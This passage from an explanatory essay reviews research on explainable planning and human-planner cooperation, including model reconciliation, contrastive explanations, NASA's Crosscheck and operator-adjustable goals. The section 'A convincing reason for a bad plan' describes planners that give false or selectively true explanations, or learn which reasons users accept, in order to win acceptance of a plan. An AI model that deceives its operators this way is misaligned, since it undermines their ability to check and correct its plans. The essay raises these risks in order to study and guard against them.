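
*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes methods for this case. The program treats the operator's model as an abstraction, a version of the planner's model with some details removed. It estimates which details she lacks from the plan she expected, then explains the problem using the simplest version of the model that shows what is wrong with her plan. For the van, that version needs elapsed time and the deadline but not the parcel limit.

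A person may not be able to follow even a short explanation in the right terms, because the 2017 method assumes that people plan as well as the planner does. For a route with ten stops, the explanation might still be two facts, but the van's operator could not confirm by hand that the plan is the best one. She would have to trust the program or test a few alternatives.

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, argue that reconciliation cannot produce explanations people understand well if the model is complex enough. That may be too pessimistic, because a planner can supply a worked comparison along with the facts. But their argument does mean that the number of corrections is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to understand. Combining two facts with the timing of every stop can take an operator more effort than checking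 five facts separately.

### A test in a mock rescue

The 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method with people. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, while a commander outside had the map from before the disaster. A route could look needlessly long to the commander, who did not know that rubble blocked a corridor.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and each explained twelve routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that the route worked and was the best, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most produced the shortest complete explanations. People can evidently explain plans this way, but in this experiment they mostly kept their explanations short only when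 asked to.

The participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes that compared the route with others the commander might expect, or worked out the cost of each, as contrastive explanation does automatically.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of twelve maps, they decided whether the robot's route was the best or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. After an explanation, they chose correctly in the large majority of cases. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and most of them strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more.

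This is good evidence that people can use corrections to a small map, but weaker evidence that explanations help people judge plans, because the robot's map was always right. When a complete explanation came with the robot's best route, "the best" was the correct answer, so a player who simply believed the robot would have scored well. Trust was not enough on a few maps, where some players received a partial explanation that showed only that the route worked, and those players generally recognised this.

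### Choosing the plan that people expect

An explicable planner tries to make the explanation unnecessary. One way to build it is to penalise a plan for looking wasteful to the operator:

score = C(π, M_R) + a × [C(π, M_H) − C_min(M_H)].

The first term is the planner's cost. The bracket contains the excess cost that the operator sees, and *a* sets how much that excess counts toward the score. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest score.

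The van's best route has a base score of 70 and looks 30 minutes too long to the operator, so its total is 70 + 30a. The route she expects has a base score of 80 and looks perfect to her, so its total is 80 whatever the value of a. The totals are equal when a is 1/3, and above that the planner proposes the expected route, which reaches C ten minutes late. The planner never chooses another order, because each has a base score of at least 80 and also looks too long. By setting a above 1/3, the company accepts a base score 10 points worse to spare the operator a route that seems to waste half an hour.

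No value of a in the formula can make an unworkable plan work. The Fetch robot cannot move without tucking its arm, so it has to explain why it does so.

In the rescue experiment, the robot's best routes had an average route cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. The expected routes needed no corrections, but their route cost was 16, nearly three times as high. Compromise routes had a route cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

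A planner can choose among such options by adding points to a plan for the attention its explanation takes, then picking the plan with the lowest total. Suppose each fact the van's operator has to take in adds 3 points. The best route needs two facts, which bring its total to 76, and it still beats the expected route. If she is busy and each fact adds 6 points, the total is 82 and the expected route wins. Giving her only one of the facts would take less of her attention but would not change her mind.

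Players asked for explanations of expected routes less often than of other routes, but still did so about a third of the time, even though the expected routes were the best ones on the players' own maps. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution. Asking for an explanation gave a player a higher expected score than guessing if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points. Players may also have missed that the route was the best on their map, since people do not plan perfectly. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper reports 447 cases in this comparison, but 27 people with twelve maps each would produce only 324.

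### What each response gives up

Explanation takes the operator's time and depends on the planner's facts being correct. Explicable planning gives up some plan quality each time. It also leaves the operator's mistake uncorrected, as does an aid that copies her own method, so the van's operator would never learn that she ignores the stops.

A planner can also easily penalize unfamiliarity twice or for the wrong reason. When Alibaba's adjusted algorithm recommended larger boxes, packers worked faster, so part of the apparent concession was a real saving. The planner's own formula should include effects like packing time, which the company can measure. The penalty a should cover only what remains, such as the time people spend disputing a plan or the harm when they follow half of it. If the van's operator would simply drive her own route after rejecting the planner's, proposing the better route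 first would lose nothing, because at worst she would drive the expected route at its usual cost of 80.

Both responses depend on a good estimate of the operator's model, as did the personalized advice that the MAHALO project developed for air traffic controllers. Suppose the planner's model of the van's operator includes only driving time, when she has also allowed for the stops and the deadline. An explicable planner with a high value of a would propose the late route to match that mistaken model, and she would wonder why the van was going to be late.

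### Asking "why not my plan?"

A contrastive explanation does not require this estimate, because the operator's question already contains the difference that matters to her. In the method of *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, the exchange has four steps:

1. The operator asks a question, such as why the van does not visit A before C.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, here that A must come before C.
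3. The original planner solves the problem again with the extra constraint.
4. The program checks that the new plan is valid in the original problem and shows both plans side by side, with the differences marked.

Three of the van's six possible routes visit A before C. Of these, the operator's own route (D-A-B-C) and D-A-C-B tie for the lowest score under the formula, 80. If the planner returns D-A-C-B, she can also require B before C. She then sees that her route saves 30 minutes of driving but reaches C ten minutes late, which adds 40 to its score.

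The planner can make this comparison without information about why the operator preferred her route. The comparison would help whether she had forgotten the deadline, had never heard of it, or knew every figure but had not added them up. If she thinks ten minutes of lateness should carry a penalty of less than 40, it also shows her where she and the formula disagree. She and the planner only need to use the same names for the places and actions.

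The paper gives the example of a warehouse where a robot, Tom, prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, long before another robot, Jerry, needs it. A user might ask why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In a plan with that delay, Tom is still in the way when Jerry arrives with a pallet, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. Tom also does nothing useful with the extra time. The early start looked unnecessary because the reason for it came later in the plan.

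To find out what people ask, the researchers showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings. Of the 168 questions they collected, 157 began with "why", and about 90% called for a comparison that the method can handle. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included a particular action at all.

In a second study, 20 volunteers imagined that they worked in the warehouse. All could ask questions and see the new plan beside the original, but only half saw the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted. That group asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group, and gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3.

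The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the reported significance is so strong that the test must have treated each person's answers as independent of one another. With ten people in each group, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Both groups received contrastive plans, so the study tested the highlighting rather than the method itself. It measured satisfaction, so it cannot show whether people became better at telling good plans from bad ones. Some participants wanted more than a comparison, such as the logic behind each decision.

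### An unfair comparison

The planner also has to evaluate the operator's idea fairly, which is difficult. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, there are two packages, two trucks and two drivers. The planner uses both trucks, but the user wants to keep one in reserve and asks for the first package to go in the same truck as the second.

If the planner starts from scratch and only has to include that action, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks, so the new plan includes the requested action without achieving its purpose.

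The planner can instead keep everything up to the user's action and replan only what follows. In a version where one driver starts far from the trucks, that driver still walks for 60 minutes to reach them, although the new plan no longer needs him, and the deliveries finish at minute 186. If the planner also reworks the part before the action, it removes the walk and the deliveries finish at minute 104. A user who saw only the first result would think keeping a truck in reserve was a much worse idea than it is.

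Borgo and colleagues found no approach that was right in every case, because an action alone does not show what the user wants to achieve with it. Letting the user ask several questions in a row, as both teams do, partly solves this problem, but only if she notices that the comparison did not address what she meant to ask.

### When the question improves the plan

In the discussion so far, the planner's plan has been the best available under its formula. But planners for large problems often stop at the best plan they can find in the time allowed, so an operator's question can lead to a better one.

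*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* reports an experiment in which a program generated questions and a planner had three minutes for each problem. The constraints added by the questions usually made plans slightly worse, but on the harder problems many of them led to better plans. The largest improvement shortened a plan of 256 time units by about 85 units.

Because adding a constraint improved the plan, the planner must have missed a better one the first time. A constraint removes possible plans and creates none, so the best remaining plan can be no better than the best original one. The constraint probably helped by removing unpromising options, which left more time to search the rest. An operator who objected to the first plan would be right here, even though the planner used the same goals and facts as she did.

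In 86 of the 840 constrained problems, the planner found no plan within the time limit, although none was shown to be impossible. A screen that reported "no plan found" could lead an operator to abandon a workable idea. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as a filling tank. No method can settle every such case, so Sarwar checks whether a plan exists by mathematically analyzing which states the system can reach within set bounds. His tool works with two planners, so a user can see whether an answer depends on which one produced it.

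Users may ask different questions as they gain experience. When engineers automated a drilling process with a planner, early users mainly asked about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked more often about individual actions. Questions about the whole model are more likely to uncover a wrong fact, so a company that offers only comparisons between plans may miss errors that affect every plan.

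### Missing activities on Mars

The team operating NASA's Perseverance rover uses a ground program called Copilot every day to help schedule the rover's activities and the times when the rover must heat instruments or sleep to recharge its battery. Copilot leaves out any activity that does not fit. The science team considers all its requested activities mandatory, so an omission looks wrong and somebody has to find the reason.

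Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe a tool, Crosscheck, that does this. Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. Crosscheck therefore looks for the earliest point in that order where the missing activity no longer fits. For an activity in 40th place, it first tries a schedule with about 20 of the highest-priority activities. If the missing activity fits, the obstacle comes later in the order; otherwise it comes earlier. By halving the range each time, Crosscheck needs about six attempts instead of 40.

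Crosscheck then finds the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. Suppose a ten-minute photograph has three constraints. It must start between 10:00 and 11:00, it needs the robotic arm, which is free until 10:30 and again from noon, and it must follow a drive that ends at 10:40. Any two of these can be met together, so an operator who checked them in pairs would find no conflict, but no time meets all three. Crosscheck tests the constraints singly, then in pairs, then in threes, and reports the first combination that fails. The team can then relax one of them, for example by allowing the photograph to start at noon.

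If these constraints leave a suitable time but the activity still fails, Crosscheck looks for a problem with energy or heating, such as a battery that would run too low.

This explanation is correct for the schedule Copilot was building, but a better schedule may exist. If an activity that could run in the morning or the afternoon takes the only morning slot, a less important activity that can run only in the morning cannot be scheduled. An operator who objects that both would fit is right, because the first could move to the afternoon, but Copilot does not go back to try this. Agrawal and colleagues accept this limitation because the same method has to run on the rover, whose processor is more than a thousand times slower than a 2016 desktop chip. The ground team also needs to learn how the rover's own scheduler will behave, including its faults.

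The model's durations may also be wrong. On an earlier rover mission, activities took on average 28% less time than planned, so an activity that Crosscheck reports as impossible might have fitted in practice.

The Mars 2020 team was using Copilot and Crosscheck in daily operations by March 2021 (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). The onboard system lets the rover adjust its schedule when, for instance, an activity fails or ends early (Connell, 2025, *Simple Planner*). It still does not reconsider activities it has already placed, according to slides from JPL (2025), the NASA laboratory that runs the mission. So people on the ground still need to know the order in which it will try the activities.

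### A convincing reason for a bad plan

All these methods can make an operator more likely to accept a plan, which is harmful if the plan is bad. Suppose again that the customer at C has cancelled the deadline but nobody has entered the change. The planner explains that C is due at minute 40 and that the stops take time. Its route is the best one in the corrected model, so the explanation meets every condition in the definition. The operator accepts the route and wastes 30 minutes of driving.

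| Response to the operator's surprise | Cost if the deadline stands | Cost if the customer has cancelled it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner explains its route and the operator accepts it | 70 | 70 |
| The planner proposes the route she expects | 80 | 40 |
| The planner explains its route and she checks the deadline before deciding | 70 | 40 |

The expected route does well in the last column only because the operator's mistake happens to suit the new situation. The third response does best in both cases, apart from requiring a phone call. It is possible only because the explanation includes the deadline. A contrastive explanation also makes it possible if it shows that her route would be late at C, but not if it shows only the totals of 70 and 80.

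An explanation can also be deliberately misleading. The original reconciliation method allows only corrections that agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues describe later work that removes this restriction and produces false explanations. They also note that systems that learn which information makes people accept a plan may give explanations that satisfy users, whether or not they are true. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a machine able to influence what people believe about it could use this ability to deceive them.

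A false reason can do harm even when the plan is good. If the planner learns that operators accept routes more readily when it cites morning traffic near A, the van's operator may accept D-C-B-A on a day when the real reason is the deadline. When the customer later cancels, the operator will not think to check the deadline, because she believes the route depends on traffic.

A planner can also mislead with true statements if it selects them carefully. In the rescue experiment, the compromise routes were worse than the robot's best ones. Each came with a single true correction, chosen to make the route look like the best available. This was meant to spare the commander a longer explanation, but a planner could use the same technique to hide a better plan.

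Neither the rescue study nor the warehouse study measured how often an explanation leads people to accept a plan based on wrong facts. An experiment could test this by giving operators sound and faulty plans with equally clear explanations and counting how many of each they accept. The experiments with unmanned vehicles give reason for concern, because fuller displays helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

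Language models make this question more pressing. One participant in the warehouse study wanted the explanation as a sentence, which a language model can write in seconds. But it can also write a fluent sentence giving a reason that played no part in the planner's calculation. It is safer to have the planner compare the routes and use the language model only to put the comparison into words, with both routes and the planner's figures for each shown beside the text. The operator can then check the sentence against the figures. But if the deadline in the planner's data is out of date, the sentence will repeat the error.

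## Letting operators adjust the planner and practise with it

An operator who asks why the planner did not choose her plan may find that its goals differ from hers. Comparing the two plans does not change the planner's formula, so the same conflict will recur the next day. Designers can let her change the formula or build the plan with the planner. She can also practise with the planner until she can tell which of its strange plans are good.

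### Changing what the planner optimises

An adjustable objective function lets the operator enter what Linegang and colleagues call implicit goals. The van's operator thought that letting the driver finish near his home at C was worth 15 minutes, and she could enter that value. The planner would then subtract 15 minutes from every route that ends at C and propose D-A-B-C, the route she wanted.

Suppose the only setting on the screen is the charge for lateness. She can still get her route by lowering the charge from 4 to 2 a minute, which brings D-A-B-C down to 60. But if another driver takes the van the next day, the planner will propose D-A-B-C again, which costs 10 more than the best route by the company's formula and no longer helps anyone. Operators can express only the goals that designers have put on the screen, and may misuse one setting to make up for a missing one.

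In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested a planner with adjustable goals on 30 students and researchers at MIT. Each participant supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed. The planner proposed schedules that the participant could accept, reject or modify.

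The planner could pursue five goals: covering unsearched areas, carrying out the participant's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Each goal the participant selected had a weight of 1. Unselected goals had a weight of 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0. The researchers did not let participants set finer weights because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

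Each participant used one of three versions of the planner in two 20-minute missions. The instructions stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, for example from searching widely to tracking every known target.

| | Fixed formula | One goal at a time | Any combination of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to the goals per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
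| Overall mission performance | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Participants' ratings of their own performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Participants who destroyed a target against the rules | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The equal performance is surprising for the mission with changing instructions, because participants with the fixed formula could not adjust it to the new priorities. But they could still steer the vehicles by creating search tasks and altering the schedule. With ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

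Choosing a single goal did help briefly. When the instructions made searching the top priority for the first five minutes, this group found more targets than the others. It was also the only group in which anyone broke the rules, and Clare and colleagues suspect that its frequent changes made errors more likely. The evidence for this is weak because only three participants broke the rules. If three of the 30 had done so at random, all three would have been in the same group about 9% of the time.

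Adjusting the goals did not noticeably add to the workload, measured by participants' own ratings and by the time they spent on tasks in each of the three groups. Participants who could combine goals answered some messages faster than those with the fixed formula, which the researchers interpret as a sign of spare mental capacity. Both groups with adjustable goals were also better at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived.

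Participants who could combine goals felt they had performed better, although the mission results did not show that they had. They were also not significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The researchers leave open whether the participants set the weights better than the designers had.

Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several drones. The instructions encouraged them to reach the most valuable targets in the least time. An interface that did not let people change the weights produced the best plans by those two measures, but participants rated the one with the most control highest. They said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as how much risk to accept.

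A commander might prefer a slower plan that avoids danger, even though it scores worse under the instructions. Once operators can change the goals, the original scoring formula no longer measures whether their changes improved the plan, and somebody has to decide whose tolerance for risk counts before those changes can be judged.

Adjustable goals do not help if the operator forgets a constraint. If the van's operator does not think of lateness, she will leave that goal switched off, receive the route she expected and arrive at C ten minutes late. Even if she switches it on, she may still get the late route if all selected goals have equal weight. At one penalty point per minute for both driving and lateness, D-A-B-C scores 50 and D-C-B-A scores 70, so the planner still proposes D-A-B-C, the late route. The company could prevent this by setting a minimum penalty for lateness that operators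 cannot lower.

*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to set unequal weights without entering numbers. The planner schedules aircraft, vehicles and crew on an aircraft carrier. The operator drags four groups, such as aircraft in the air and aircraft on deck, onto five levels of importance, which determine the weights. The screen then compares the proposed schedule with the current one for each group, so the operator can see how much worse off her ranking would leave the groups she placed lower. The team chose rankings because people judge relative importance better than absolute importance. It had not yet been able to run in-depth usability tests with experts.

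### Building a plan in turns

An operator who objects to one part of a plan may not want to change the formula for all of it. In shared planning, she and the planner take turns building or repairing the plan. The van's operator could set the first stop and let the planner arrange the rest. In vehicle-routing experiments by Scott and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues cite, people's interventions improved the results, although some people worked with the algorithm more successfully than others.

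The operator can also do most of the planning while the planner checks for problems. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes such a system, RADAR, using the example of a fire chief. The chief writes the plan, and RADAR works out the "landmarks", conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. A big fire, for example, requires big fire engines and rescuers. If too few are available, RADAR warns the chief before the plan reaches the step that needs them, so the chief does not have to keep track of every resource.

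All seven people surveyed found RADAR's alerts relevant, and six felt in control of the planning. Four thought an alert should stop a faulty plan, while the other three preferred a warning they could ignore. Their disagreement matters when the planner has outdated data, because an alert that stops plans would then block a good plan. The survey did not measure whether RADAR improved anyone's plan.

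Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, describe a later version that can also repair a plan, complete it and explain its suggestions. The operator can reject individual parts of an explanation. For example, RADAR's model requires the commander to alert a station's fire chief before sending either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, so RADAR updates its model and replans. The update gives the planner a fact it lacked if the commander is right, but adds his mistake to its model if he is wrong.

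Because fire chiefs are hard to recruit, the researchers tested similar tools with 56 students, who each made two plans for completing a graduate degree. A valid plan had to satisfy rules about credits, required courses, a specialisation and a thesis committee. All the students could check whether their plan was valid. One group could also see which rule their plan broke, another could ask the planner to complete the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

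Students with both tools finished significantly faster than students with neither, but having only one tool made no significant difference. The recorded times included writing feedback, and students without the tools wrote significantly more about the features they wanted, which may explain part of the gap. More importantly, many students without the tools failed to produce a valid plan.

Students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times on average, then deleted and replaced many of the suggested courses. Grover and colleagues infer that the planner lacked information about the students' preferences. A plan can satisfy every degree rule and still contain courses that don't interest the student. Editing let students add their implicit goals directly to the plan.

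The study did not score the finished plans, so we cannot tell whether the edits improved them. The students' satisfaction is little evidence either way, because it hardly differed between groups. Each group had 13 to 15 students, and about half of those in each group with suggestions were happy with their final plan, compared with six in the group that had only the error messages.

Users of AI agents can also edit a plan when the agent, a language model that carries out tasks with other software, shows them its steps before running them. Someone booking a flight might improve the plan by adding her preference for a morning departure. She might also delete a step that checks the visa rules because she does not see why it is there. The students' planner could check every edited plan against the rules of the degree, but an agent that plans in ordinary language may have no complete list of rules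 to check against. In that case, an editing screen alone would not warn her that she had removed a necessary step.

### Sharing the work under time pressure

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied what happens when an operator has little time to choose between planning by hand and using the machine. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who matched missiles to missions. Each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. Participants also weighed the mission's priority, the missile's chance of hitting the target and the number of days until its ship returned to port.

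An automatic matching function produced a solution that met the hard constraints but was usually not the best. Participants completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

Participants had about twice the odds of making more use of the automatic function in the scenario with new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The researchers attribute this to time pressure. But the new orders also gave participants a second problem to solve, so they might have used the function more even with plenty of time. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

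Some participants refused to use the function because it was unfamiliar and the researchers had told them its solutions were probably not the best. They thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that the new orders affected these people most. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the function at that point but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

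The best result in the scenario with new orders came from someone who reran the automatic function and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. One person's result cannot show that this method is generally best, but it is a sensible way to share the work because the machine quickly meets the hard constraints and leaves the person time to improve the rest.

In this experiment, the machine planned only when someone asked it to. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, instead let either the operator or the planner start a change to the plan, reasoning that nobody can know in advance which will be better at a particular part of the problem. Eight German Army aviators flew simulated helicopter missions with and without the planner. They found its advice more of a help than a hindrance, but eight people were too few for firm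 statistical conclusions.

### When a little control is enough

Letting an operator adjust a plan may improve the plan, or it may make her more willing to use one that was already good. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) separated these effects in forecasting tasks by limiting people's changes so tightly that they could hardly affect accuracy.

Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and they earned more money for more accurate predictions. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

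| Changes that people could make if they chose the model | Share who chose it, first experiment | Share who chose it, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each prediction | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each prediction | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each prediction | Not tested | 68% |

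In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's predictions made smaller errors on average than people who could not. Adjustments limited to 2 percentiles cannot explain much of this difference. Even if every adjustment had gone the full 2 percentiles in the right direction, the model's average error would have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.5, and people moved the predictions by just 1.33 on average. They did better mainly because more of them used the model instead of their own, less accurate predictions.

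A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasted after people saw how well they had done. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose to use it again.

This is useful if the machine's advice is good, but it may also make people more willing to use poor advice. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people preferred to use an earlier, non-expert participant's forecasts when allowed to modify them. Suppose the customer at C has cancelled the deadline, and the planner lets the operator move the van's departure by two minutes. If she accepts D-C-B-A because she has this small amount of control, she still wastes 30 minutes of driving.

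Small changes are also riskier in a plan than in a forecast. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can add at most 2 percentiles to its error, but swapping the last two stops of D-C-B-A raises its cost from 70 to 80, which removes its whole advantage over the operator's route. A limit on the size of changes would also block some of the most valuable overrides. After the cancellation, for example, the right correction is to reverse the entire route. It would be better to let the operator delete the deadline and have the planner calculate a new route.

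To find out how letting operators edit plans helps, a company could save the original and edited versions of each plan and score both using the facts available at the time and the goals the operator would accept. It would also need a comparison group that could accept or reject plans but not edit them. If editing doesn't improve the plans but leads people to accept more of the good ones, its benefit comes only from greater acceptance. The test should include faulty plans to check whether people who can edit also accept more of those.

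Neither the unmanned-vehicle experiment nor the degree-plan study compared individual plans with and without the participants' changes. The vehicle experiment measured the results of whole missions and of some five-minute parts of them. The degree study recorded the edits but did not score the plans before and after them.

### Practising with a tip from the machine

Practice can improve an operator's judgment as well as her willingness to use the planner. But people often learn slowly from experience, because the result of one decision depends on many later ones. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) tested whether a short tip from a machine could speed up this learning.

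They built a computer game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The chef is good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. Players learn how long a worker takes for a task only by assigning it. The best possible result is 20 steps with all three workers and 34 without the chef.

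A program first learned to play the game well. It then searched recordings of people's games for the single rule that would have helped them most. Let Q*(s, a) be the best total result a player can still achieve after taking action a in situation s. The estimated gain from a tip is

gain = sum over all recorded decisions of [Q*(s, action with the tip) − Q*(s, action the player took)].

This method can favour correcting a rare mistake that wastes many steps over a common one that wastes few. Suppose that, in 100 games, players make one mistake 80 times, wasting 1 step each time, and another 20 times, wasting 6 steps each time. Correcting the common mistake would save 80 steps, while correcting the rare one would save 120. The estimate assumes that players with the tip will mostly face the same situations as players without it.

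For the fully staffed kitchen, the program's tip was "chef should never plate". A player who follows it may have to leave the chef idle while a finished burger waits for a plate. This looks wasteful, but it keeps the chef free for the next burger that needs cooking.

The researchers collected games from 355 people to generate the tips, then tested them on 2,328 others. They assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

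- no tip
- the program's tip
- the tip that earlier players had suggested most often
- a tip about the most common difference between people's play and the best play

Some participants played three rounds with a full staff. Others played two such rounds and then four without the chef, so they had to give up habits they had just learned. In this second version, everyone saw the tip about the chef in the first two rounds, and the groups received different tips only after the chef had left.

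The program's tips improved performance more than the alternatives did. Not everyone followed the tips, but players understood the purpose of the tips better as they gained experience. They also combined the tips with what they had learned from playing and found further improvements that the tips did not mention. Bastani and colleagues measured performance by the number of steps, so this is evidence of better plans, not just greater acceptance.

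Finding those further improvements matters because a correct tip can fail if the player handles the later steps badly. A similar tip for the van's operator would be "If C is due before minute 42.5, drive to C first." With C due at minute 40, the tip helps her only if she also works out that she should visit B before A.

Feedback on their own errors may help people learn this kind of thing. Among the students who planned their degrees, the two groups whose software showed which rule they had broken sped up most on their second plan. Students seldom opened the planner's explanations, so the explanations probably contributed little. The strike planners also did better in the opening minutes of their second scenario than in those of their first, which suggests that their training had been too short.

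The kitchen game was easier to learn from than most work. It had no chance events, and players could try the same problem again and see whether they needed fewer steps. A dispatcher rarely finds out how a rejected route would have gone. Her company could give her this feedback by replaying past days in a simulator with both her route and the planner's, much as UPS had its drivers take simulated rides before they used ORION. If the planner begins with familiar advice, the company could also use the results to judge when she is ready for less familiar plans.

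The planner should be wrong on some of the practice days. An operator who trains only on strange routes that turn out to be better may learn to accept any strange route. For the van, the company could mix days when the deadline at C stands with days when a note from the customer cancels it. Her training has worked if she accepts D-C-B-A on the first kind of day and rejects it on the second.
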